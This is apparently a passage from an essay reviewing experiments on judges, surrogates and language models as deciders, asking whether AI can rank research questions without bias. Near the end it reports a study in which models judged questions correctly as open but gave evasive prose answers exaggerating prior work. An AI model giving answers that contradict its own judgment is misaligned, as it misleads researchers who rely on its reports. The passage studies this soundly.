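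A larger experiment also found no evidence that sympathy mattered. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they had to choose which state's law applied. Some judges had to use a fixed rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and others an open-ended standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Critics of the standard expect it to let bias in, according to a summary on the blog Conflict of Laws. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard.

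An experiment with 61 judges could easily miss a sympathy effect of 20 points, so both experiments are compatible with a modest effect. But they give little support to the idea that judges' feelings routinely decide cases.

Political leanings may be easier to keep out of a verdict. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues asked 253 American judges and a sample of the public to interpret statutes in invented cases. One case asked whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that these people were helping migrants cross the border, and others that they were building a border fence. Members of the public divided along political and cultural lines, depending on which group they read about. Judges with different outlooks mostly agreed. The same judges divided much as the public did over the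 risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, so they had political leanings but kept them out of their legal rulings.

This is good evidence for the commitment answer, at least about people. The judges succeeded through training and professional habit, without having to be indifferent to politics. They may be less practised at noticing pity for a particular defendant, which would explain why the war crimes case had a different result. But nobody has tested the effects of both political leanings and pity on the same judges with the same case.

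### Language models on the same cases

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. None of the prompts they tried made it decide more like the human judges, and they concluded that it was a "formalist judge", one that follows legal rules and disregards everything else.

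A lack of feelings about the defendant can't be the whole explanation for why GPT-4o did better, because the law students had feelings and decided in the same way. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes another explanation, which Posner offered in a 2026 lecture. He thinks that AI systems learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not the motives behind it. The judges in the 2016 experiment left sympathy out of their written reasons, so such opinions would contain little evidence of it for a system to learn from.

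If Posner is right, a system may get closer to a standard by learning from the reasons people give than from their verdicts. Funders rarely write that they rejected a malaria project because its applicants came from an unfashionable university, even when that influenced them. A research ranker that learned from funders' stated criteria might therefore avoid a bias that it would probably inherit from their grant decisions.

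Posner and Saran later repeated the car accident experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech technology magazine, reports how often each decider reached the legally correct result:

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
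| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

None of these models had any obvious stake in who paid for the accident, yet their scores range from 50 to 100 percent. If each outcome was correct in half the versions of the case, a decider that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. Lacking a stake therefore doesn't make a system accurate. GPT-5 presumably outscored GPT-4.1 because it is better at legal reasoning.

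With only 61 judges, the true rate behind their 52 percent could be anywhere from about 40 to 65 percent. GPT-5's perfect score came from asking one model many times, which is more like questioning one judge repeatedly than questioning many judges. The cases were also all versions of one accident, so the score is little evidence of how GPT-5 would do on other kinds of case.

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. A defender of the stake answer could similarly argue that someone who cares about the outcome of research will notice when the official criteria favor a foolish choice. This would be easier to accept if the judges had departed from the law in the same versions of the case and in the same direction, as independent judges who all saw the same injustice would tend to do. Departures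 caused by carelessness would be less consistent. In the lecture, Posner described the judges' decisions as inconsistent and said that they sometimes made factual or legal errors, so at least some of the departures were mistakes.

Language models can also respond to things that should not matter. Scottish Legal News, in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, reports that researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found every major model they tested susceptible to the quality of legal arguments. Some of this is desirable, since a good argument should persuade a judge, but it becomes a problem when the weaker case is argued by the better lawyer. A ranker with this weakness would favour questions whose supporters write well.

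*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper cautiously uses this average as a benchmark, because nobody knows the correct sentence, and suggests that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

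This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that answered "9 years" to every case, without reading the file, would be only 1 year away. If all five judges were too harsh on a certain kind of offender, their average would be too harsh as well, and a program that shared their bias would score well. Similarly, a research ranker could score well by agreeing with reviewers who all undervalued malaria.

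### Choosing for a patient

When an unconscious patient needs treatment, doctors often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. Of the cases researchers have measured, this is the closest to deciding by another person's interests, and it has a clearer right answer than most legal cases. To test how well relatives do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still answer, ask whether she would want a certain treatment, and separately ask her relative to predict her answer.

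*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' treatment wishes 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

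Most surrogates care deeply about the patient, so a stake in the patient's welfare evidently doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what the patient wants. That stake may even get in the way. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the people whose choices they were predicting. A daughter who would never want a ventilator may find it hard to believe that her father would. Since she may be doing her best to predict his wishes, this seems to be an error about what he wants.

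A simple statistical rule has no wishes to project. In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler estimated that predicting whatever most people want in the circumstances would be about as accurate as asking surrogates. But such a rule is wrong about everyone who differs from the majority. If 80 percent of patients would refuse a treatment, it predicts refusal for the other 20 percent too. A daughter may be right less often overall and still know that her father belongs to the minority. A research ranker that relied on what most people want would likewise do worst by people with unusual needs, such as patients with a rare disease.

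Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a person's writing could predict that person's choices more accurately. They argue that such a predictor is feasible and desirable but don't test one on patients. A fair test would report accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority. Otherwise, a predictor could score well by giving the majority's answer without using anything the patient wrote.

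Even a successful test with patients would not settle whether a system can rank research questions. A patient's considered answer largely settles what she wants, so predicting her verdict is almost the same task as applying her standard. But a system that ranks research questions can't ask Kitcher's ideal participants what they want.

### Advisers with a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers whose interests conflicted with their clients'. Estimators judged the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar more closely and then suggest a figure. The researchers paid all estimators for accuracy, but they paid some advisers when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimator guessed high.

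Advisers with a reason to help suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 if they did. Disclosure may have made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, or led them to expect the estimators to discount their advice. The estimators did discount it, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate than when they didn't know about the conflict.

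The experiment shows that a conflicting stake can make advice worse. It also suggests that telling a funder about a ranker's biases won't be enough to protect her, because she would still have to know how large they are and correct for them. But the experiment cannot show whether a helpful stake is necessary, because the pay of advisers with no conflict also depended on the result, and no group received fixed pay.

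A group of advisers paid a flat fee would be the most useful test of the stake answer. If they were less accurate than advisers paid a bonus for accuracy, this would suggest that people work harder when they gain from the right answer. It would still be unclear whether a program needs such an incentive to compare two numbers carefully.

### A taste for machine-written text

A research ranker reads descriptions of questions, and language models now write many of those descriptions. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour model-written text. They collected 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description, and had five language models write their own versions. They showed a model the two descriptions of an item as if they belonged to different items and asked which item it would recommend. Each pair appeared in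 both orders, because models often favour whatever comes first. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what.

| Item | Writer of machine text | Machine text chosen by models | Machine text chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstract | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film summary | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
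| Paper abstract | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summary | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The results on abstracts are the most relevant to a research ranker. In *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked the models which of two papers would be more appropriate for a literature review. Both abstracts described the same paper, so neither choice was better by that standard. A consistent preference for either the human-written or the GPT-4 abstracts suggests that style influenced the judgment. The human raters showed such a preference too, choosing GPT-4's abstracts 61 percent of the time.

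The 2024 version called the result for papers inconclusive, partly because models may write better abstracts and partly because an abstract's style may fairly represent the paper's. The comparison with people also treated undecided answers inconsistently. It counted a person with no preference as not choosing the machine text, but left out a model that made no clear choice. Without the undecided answers, people in that version chose GPT-4's abstracts 65 percent of the time instead of 60. The human figures are also rough, since only about six people rated each type of item. The difference for products is much harder to dismiss. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al.*, point out that the human descriptions came from real shopping sites, where sellers often hire professionals to write them.

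Suppose a ranker with this bias compares 100 pairs of equally significant questions, and a language model like GPT-4 has described one question in each pair. If the ranker chose as the models did with abstracts, it would put the machine-described question first in 78 pairs. The experiment doesn't show how often the bias would outweigh a real difference in significance.

### Interest or error?

A preference for their own work would be one sign that the models had an interest. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 2025 data to look for this preference. Because the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them, the results form a five-by-five grid for each type of item. All the models choose some writers' texts more often, and some models choose machine text more often than others do. After allowing for both tendencies, Żatuchin checked whether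 models chose their own text more often than expected.

They favored their own text by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. For paper abstracts, they chose their own text 1 point less often than expected. The analysis would very probably have detected an average preference of 5 points, but not one below about 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, though anyone can check the figures against public data.

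So these models shared a preference for machine prose but did not detectably favour their own over other models'. Familiarity may explain this. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, found that models give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. All five models in the reanalysis date from before 2025, but a 2026 test by Yang and colleagues, also cited by Żatuchin, didn't show a general self-preference either. Of 20 models judging pairs of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

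A model could still have a stake in the success of machine-written work in general, which is different from a preference for certain sentences. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the model the same question but change what happens afterward. A funder would pay whoever wrote the chosen abstract in one version and whoever wrote the rejected abstract in the other.

A model that mistakes familiar prose for quality should choose GPT-4's abstracts about 78 percent of the time in both versions. If it instead wanted machine-written work to get the money, it should choose them much less often in the second version. This is the same test as connecting a chess classifier to a robot that plays the lowest-rated move. The researchers would have to check that the model understood the payment rule. They would also need a control, such as having the model choose between long and short abstracts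 written by people. If a preference for long abstracts reversed too, the model might just be reacting to the strange rule.

Changing the author's name would be a less conclusive test. Żatuchin reports that Chae and colleagues found in 2026 that labelling a text as the model's own shifts its score even when nothing else changes. Style alone can't explain that shift, but a model might have learned to associate the label with good answers without having any interest in who gets the credit.

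Żatuchin reports that in one study of tasks with checkable answers, strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right. In another study, rewriting both answers in one style reduced the models' preference for their own by a third to a half. A research ranker could likewise rewrite every proposal in one style before comparing them. But if the ranker had a stake in the outcome, it might find another way to favour the same authors, so removing one cue would protect much less.

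The same question applies to the judges' sympathy. A judge who pities a defendant may want him to go free, or may unknowingly read an ambiguous fact in his favour while trying to be neutral. The experiments show that an irrelevant detail changed verdicts in the war crimes case, but they don't show which of these happened.

### Cases without a ready answer

Most of these experiments use familiar kinds of problem, even when the details are new. The car accident had a legally correct result, the patients could say what they wanted, and the abstracts described published papers. The war crimes appeal was closer to an open case because its precedent was weak, but that also makes it hard to say who decided it correctly.

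In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast the US Supreme Court's decision in every case argued on its merits in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some things surprisingly well, but much of their success with individual justices relied on patterns in which justices usually vote together. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

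Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 to decide in the car accident experiment, and it followed the law perfectly. When Stillwell and Harrington asked it and the other models to predict court decisions, the models often expected ideology to matter where a technical point settled the case. The cases were very different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the distinction between applying a standard and predicting a verdict. Poorly predicting a court's decision is therefore not evidence that a model would apply the law badly itself.

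None of this tests whether a system can extend a standard to a new kind of case, because the models were only forecasting. Even ordinary interpretation can be unstable. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2026) finds that models' legal judgments depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the method of processing the output, and the choice of model. This instability is bad for accuracy, but it doesn't look like the effect of a stake, which should push verdicts towards the same outcome whatever the question's wording.

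A much steadier leaning appears when the standard is incomplete. Suppose a company has promised goods to a buyer at a profit of $10,000, and another customer offers a deal worth $25,000. If the company breaks its promise and pays the first buyer $8,000 in compensation, it still makes $17,000. Whether it should do this depends partly on how much it cares about keeping its word.

Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which researchers collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract. In the basic version, where the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

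Each model may have learned a different default for how much a promise counts, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5 wants people to break contracts. But the client gets that default without choosing it, and would probably never notice if she consulted only one model. If the researchers added that she cared only about profit, or that she would give up $7,000 to keep her word, models applying her standard should move towards the same advice. If they still disagreed, the defaults would be overriding her stated wishes. The same check would work on two research rankers that disagreed about what was "significant". Researchers could give both rankers the funder's priorities and see how much of the disagreement remained.

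## Tests of models that rank research

Citations, reviews and ratings show what scientists think of each other's work, and developers can train a model to predict these judgments. Whether the model can also apply a standard of significance depends on which judgments it learned from and how well it ranks work that scientists haven't judged.

### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to pick which of two papers would have more impact. Following David Hume, they argue that taste is more than private preference when qualified judges reach a joint verdict, and they treat citations as the verdict of the scientific community. A paper's impact is then the total number of citations it can expect:

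impact(p) = E[c<sub>1</sub>(p)] + E[c<sub>2</sub>(p)] + E[c<sub>3</sub>(p)] + …

Here c<sub>t</sub>(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t.

The training data came from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by the end of 2024. Each pair matched two papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers and papers in crowded fields have had more chances to be cited. The more cited paper in each pair had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30 percent of its own total. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

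For each pair of papers, the prompt contains both titles, abstracts and dates, and the question of which paper has more citations. The model writes a group of answers, each with some reasoning and a choice. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If three answers out of four are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58, and the wrong one scores (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

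Tong and colleagues call the result Scientific Judge. Its reward depends only on a fixed record of citations, so training never rewards it for influencing what researchers do. They built one version from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and it improved on every test:

| Test | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, 1,000 pairs kept out of training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
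| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The improvement on recent papers held up when the researchers used only papers published after the original model's release, so that it could not have been trained on them. Author fame doesn't explain much of the improvement either, since training still raised accuracy by at least 8 points when both papers in a pair had links to the same computer science professor.

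An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the more cited paper whichever of the two is shown first. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to ignore the order. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters went from 5.3 percent to 61.9 percent. It had probably been choosing by position at first, since 5.3 percent is far below the score for random guessing.

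The main test is also easier than making a real ranking, because the more cited paper in each pair leads by at least 32 citations and by at least half its own total. A funder needs most help with proposals that are closely matched. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on this test without the special training, so a general-purpose model could already predict which paper would be cited more almost as well as the specially trained model.

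### Fields outside the training data

A stricter test of how a model handles new cases is to train it on one field and try it on others. Tong and colleagues trained a separate version of the same 30-billion-parameter model on computer science alone. The last column gives results for the version trained on every field, for comparison.

| Field | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
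|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Others, such as economics and statistics | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| All pairs | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The 76.4 percent figure includes computer science. In physics, training on computer science improved the model about two-fifths as much as training on the full training set did, and in mathematics about a third as much. The full set was nearly ten times as large as its computer science part, so some of the remaining difference may come from having more examples rather than from having physics examples.

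With an older Qwen model of similar size, the full gain carried over to other fields. Training on computer science raised its score from 63.5 to 81.8 percent, and training on all fields raised it to 81.5 percent. This model had more room to improve, and perhaps much of what it learned was to ignore the order in which the papers were shown, which helps equally in every field.

Some signs of a highly cited paper may also be the same across fields. In one example, Scientific Judge compares a method for optimizing language models with a method for producing training data. It correctly picks the first as the more cited, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms stay useful longer than data pipelines. A similar argument would favour a general theorem over a special case.

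These results count somewhat against McDowell's prediction that an outsider who learns only from past verdicts will fail on new cases, at least if the verdicts are citations. But physics was new only to the last stage of training. The original model had already learned from a lot of text and could predict physics citations fairly well. The questions were also familiar to physicists, who have been citing each other for generations. A novel case would be more like early chaos theory, when nobody knew which papers the field would come to value.

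### What citations leave out

Scientific Judge is prompted to pick the paper with more citations, so every accuracy figure, even in a new field, measures how well it predicts people's verdicts on papers. That is not necessarily a defect. Citations, review scores and online attention come from different people at different times, and a model trained on citations got better at predicting all three. The three may share a cause, such as the quality of the work, but they may also reflect fashion, because reviewers and readers of the same period tend to admire the same techniques. The tests don't distinguish these explanations, since none of them uses pairs in which the fashionable paper is the less significant one.

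Pairing papers within subfields also removes the comparisons that matter most for setting priorities. Scientific Judge is trained to predict which of two cosmology papers will get more citations, but its training pairs never match a paper from arXiv's cosmology section with one from its neuroscience section. If someone gave it such a pair with its usual prompt, the correct answer would depend partly on how many researchers work in each field. A field with 10,000 new papers a year produces far more citations than one with 500, regardless of how much people need or want its answers.

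Tong and colleagues accept that citations are an imperfect measure of impact, and mention papers that become influential only after a long delay. Mendel's paper would be an extreme example. Tong and colleagues' definition of impact would eventually count such a paper's citations, but a model trained on citation counts from one date has little chance to learn about citations that come later.

These gaps could matter more when the judge is used to train another model. Scientific Thinker takes a recent, highly cited paper as input and generates several follow-up ideas. A small version of Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of five, an idea that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. Scientific Thinker therefore learns to produce ideas that the judge ranks highly, including any it ranks highly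 by mistake.

A panel of three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5 percent of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73.0 percent, so most of the gain over an even split didn't require training on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows only that other models predicted more impact from the trained model's ideas.

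### Asking scientists what interests them

Citations are also a poor guide to curiosity, which Kitcher counts as a source of significance in its own right. A more direct approach is to ask scientists what interests them. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) did this with a system called SciMuse. The system links 123,128 scientific concepts by how often they appear together in 58 million papers. GPT-4 then uses two scientists' recent work to propose a joint project.

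110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated 4,451 of these ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average rating was 2.4, and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

The ratings give some evidence that ideas expected to attract more citations arouse less curiosity. For some ideas, Gu and Krenn gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that another program predicted would attract many citations, and for others a random pair. The ideas with high predicted citations had an average rating of 2.35, and those from random pairs 2.45. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, so the evidence is weak. But it fits another pattern in the data, in which ideas with highly cited concepts had higher predicted impact but aroused less interest.

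Two methods could partly predict which ideas would receive a 4 or 5. A small neural network learned from past ratings and from the positions of the concepts in the graph, without reading the ideas. GPT-4o, which was given no ratings, read two ideas at a time, along with titles of the scientist's recent papers, and predicted which idea the scientist would find more interesting. The Elo method, which is used to rank chess players, turned tens of thousands of these predictions into a ranking.

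For a random pair of ideas, one highly rated and one rated lower, GPT-4o's ranking put the highly rated idea first 67 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the neural network, 60 percent for the older GPT-3.5, and 50 percent for guessing. The neural network did better on its first five choices, 49 percent of which had high ratings, compared with 46 percent of GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o presumably had no curiosity about these projects, so a system can predict some of what interests a scientist without sharing the interest. It is hard to say how much more a better model could predict, because only one scientist rated each idea, only once, and might have rated it differently a week later. If curiosity is as unstable as Magnus thinks, even a perfect model might not get far above 67 percent. The average rating fell by only about 0.2 points over the 48-idea questionnaire, which suggests that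 fatigue had little overall effect, but individual ratings could still have shifted a great deal.

Predicting the ratings also didn't explain them, and Krenn and Champion write that the SciMuse team cannot yet say what makes an idea interesting, even with more than 4,000 rated ideas. For example, scientists gave lower ratings to projects with colleagues whose work was far from their own. They may dislike combining distant fields or prefer projects close to what they already do, and the study couldn't separate these explanations.

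If scientists mostly prefer familiar work, a ranker trained on their ratings would suggest more of what each scientist is already doing. This would be a serious flaw in a standard for a whole society's research, even if every scientist liked the suggestions.

Gu and Krenn also asked seven doctoral students to write ideas from the same kind of material, with ten minutes for each idea and no internet. Six group leaders rated these ideas without knowing their source. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50, and the newer GPT-5.2's 2.58, differences too small to be meaningful. The comparison gives no sign that a lack of curiosity made the models' ideas worse. But it doesn't show that curiosity is useless for finding questions, because the students had little time and the models had read far more.

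### Choosing a project's next step

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid using citations as a measure because citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories and take years to arrive. They instead test the choice of what a project should do next, a decision researchers make all the time.

The researchers began with 41 machine learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the tested models' stated training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, main results and suggestions for future work, and reworded the suggestions in a standard style. For each suggestion, the researchers searched the future plans in similar papers for a rival that was about as long, clearly different, and plausible as a next step for the project. Claude's screening and a manual check left 80 pairs from 19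 papers.

One project trained a program to search biomedical papers and answer questions about them. The researchers suggested giving the program tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations between papers. The rival plan in the test was to let experts approve or redirect the program's decisions. Both plans are sensible, and the test records which one the researchers recommended but has no correct answer.

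Eight models compared each pair in both orders. The last column of the table combines both orders, so a model gets half credit for a pair if its choice depended on the order.

| Model | Authors' plan in both orders | Rival plan in both orders | Choice depended on order | Authors' plan, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
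| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| Flipping a coin | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

All the models chose the authors' plan more often than chance. They also consistently chose the rival plan in 169 cases, counting each model's judgment of each pair as one case. With only 80 pairs, each model's figures are uncertain by about ten points either way, so most of the differences between neighbouring models in the table are too small to be meaningful.

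In a pilot study, ten people tried 23 of the pairs, each seeing a pair in only one order. They declined to choose 13 times, mostly because an option made no sense to them or they lacked information. They chose the authors' plan in 58 of the other 95 answers, or 61 percent. The models' comparable figures, in the last column of the table, range from 55 to 76 percent, but cover all 80 pairs. This small group did not clearly do better than the models. For most of them, a bachelor's degree was their highest qualification, and experienced researchers might choose differently.

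The authors' plan also may not reflect what they value, because researchers often use a paper's last page to mention work they would like somebody else to do. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that a rival plan taken from a similar paper could be the better choice, so they speak of agreement with the authors instead of accuracy.

### Poor modelling or a leaning?

When a model consistently chooses the rival plan, it may have misjudged what the project's researchers want, or it may have a leaning of its own towards a different kind of research. In a check that bears on this, Trehan and Chopra asked the models to predict which plan the researchers would choose in the cases of consistent disagreement.

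Suppose a model can predict that the authors would choose plan A, but it ranks plan B higher. It should pick B when asked what the project should do next, and A when asked what the authors would do. If it can't predict the authors' choice, it may well pick B both times, because the plan it ranks higher is also its best guess at what they would choose.

Gemini 3 Pro was unavailable for this check, which left 157 cases from seven models. The models kept choosing the rival plan in 114 cases (73 percent). In 32 cases their choice came to depend on the order of the options, and they switched consistently to the authors' plan in only 11.

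Even the 11 switches may not show that the models distinguished the authors' view from their own. When the researchers kept the original question but deleted the description of the project's goal, the same seven models also switched to the authors' plan 11 times. GPT-5.2 Pro is a possible exception. It switched in 5 of its 24 cases when predicting the authors' choice, but never in more than one when the researchers only changed the wording.

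In one clear example, Claude Opus 4.5 changed its answer when it predicted what the authors would do instead of choosing for itself. The project was an assistant for scientists that sent each task to the right specialised program 90 percent of the time. Claude's own preference was to make long tasks more reliable, because at 90 percent per step, only about 35 percent of ten-step tasks would succeed. When predicting the authors' choice, it noticed that one program received the right tasks only 75 percent of the time, and correctly concluded that they planned to fix this weakness, which they had reported.

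In most cases, though, the models seem to have misjudged the authors. A standard text-comparison program rated the authors' plan closer in meaning to the project description in 64 of the 80 pairs, so a rule that always chose the closer plan would have agreed with the authors 80 percent of the time. Trehan and Chopra warn that the differences in closeness are small, but the rule is still a useful benchmark. They repeated the prediction question only for the cases of disagreement, so the models' overall accuracy at predicting authors is unknown. But even if each of the seven models had predicted all the remaining pairs correctly, none would have exceeded 79 percent.

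The models' mistakes were more similar than poor modelling can explain. If each model had chosen the rival plan independently at the average rate, four or more models would have chosen it on about 11 pairs. Instead, four or more chose it on 24 pairs, and all eight did on three of those. Those rival plans may actually have been better, or the models may share a default idea of good research, acquired from similar training data.

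The kinds of plan the models chose hint at such a default. In 35 cases, the authors wanted to change their method or apply it to something practical, and the model chose to test it on a larger scale or in more settings. The reverse never happened. In one case, the authors wanted to build their method into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro classed this as engineering and chose to test how widely the method worked, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the authors' plan. However, Trehan and Chopra don't report how often the pairs offered each kind of choice. Several models also often made the same choice on the same pair, so the 35 cases may come from only a few projects.

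The two explanations are compatible. The models didn't know enough about the authors, so they fell back on a shared default. Relatives who choose for a patient make a similar error when their predictions of the patient's wishes drift towards their own. The models' default would be a leaning in the form of a habit of judgment, which is less than a stake in the outcome. The experiment couldn't have revealed a stake because it didn't vary the consequences of a model's choice.

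As with the advice on breaking contracts, researchers could test how strong the default is by telling the models what the authors hope to achieve or showing them the authors' earlier papers, and then counting the remaining disagreements.

The study has other limits. It covers only machine learning, and each model answered each prompt once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared the descriptions and screened the rival plans, so its judgments of which next steps were plausible influenced every pair.

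### Sound judgments, misleading answers

A model can also judge a question correctly and then give a misleading answer about it. For *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) collected 40 research questions from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted. Each model searched the earlier literature, without access to the new paper, and answered an ordinary request about whether anyone had already studied the question. In a separate session, it had to give a yes-or-no answer to the same request, using the papers it had found.

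GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, correctly answered no for 98 percent of the questions, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers stated plainly that the question was open. That gap of 90 percentage points compares with gaps of 30 to 62 points for five other leading models. In one case, the smaller GPT-6 Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially", although it separately estimated a 30 percent chance that anyone had studied the question.

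All 40 questions were open, so a model that always said no would have scored 100 percent. Zyskind therefore also tested questions that published papers had answered, together with altered versions that apparently nobody had studied. With the two kinds weighted equally, the models were right 89 to 99 percent of the time. When given the relevant paper, they said plainly at least 88 percent of the time that the question had already been answered.

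A cautious answer is sometimes useful, because a researcher should know if earlier papers cover most of what she plans to do, even if her exact question is open. But the models' answers often exaggerated how much earlier papers had done. For the questions from accepted papers, the answers included 43 claims that an earlier paper had answered the question or come very close. A separate check found 34 of these claims wrong. When the models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34.

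The exaggeration depended heavily on which papers the models were given. Zyskind gave them an open question with four related papers, then replaced the closest paper with one that only shared its topic. The share of evasive answers fell from 61 to 33 percent, while the yes-or-no judgments changed much less. A ranker that wrote a summary of each question and compared the summaries would tend to mark down questions close to existing work, even when it could identify them as open.

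More capable models gave more accurate judgments but tended to have larger gaps. Zyskind tested a simple repair, building each answer from a template that gave the model's yes-or-no judgment first and then used the model's separate checks to explain what the closest paper had left open. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8 to 95 percent. When all six models had the same papers, the template raised the share from 52 to 92 percent, while only asking the models to begin with their judgment raised it to 63 percent. Other language models assessed most of the answers and papers, so human readers might arrive at somewhat different figures.

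A model whose written advice seems to undervalue new research may still be able to judge that research correctly, so testers need to look at its answers to narrow questions as well as its advice.

### Who decides what is novel?

Asking for a grade instead of prose doesn't solve the problem. Zyskind asked the same six models to grade the novelty of questions from 1 to 5. The grades separated open questions from answered ones barely better than chance, but the models' direct estimates of whether anyone had studied the question separated them well.

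Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared model judges with human experts. They reconstructed the research questions of 746 computer science papers, then gave six models the earlier papers behind each question and had them write five questions of their own. In further runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored all the questions for originality, how well they addressed a gap, and how far they were from obvious.

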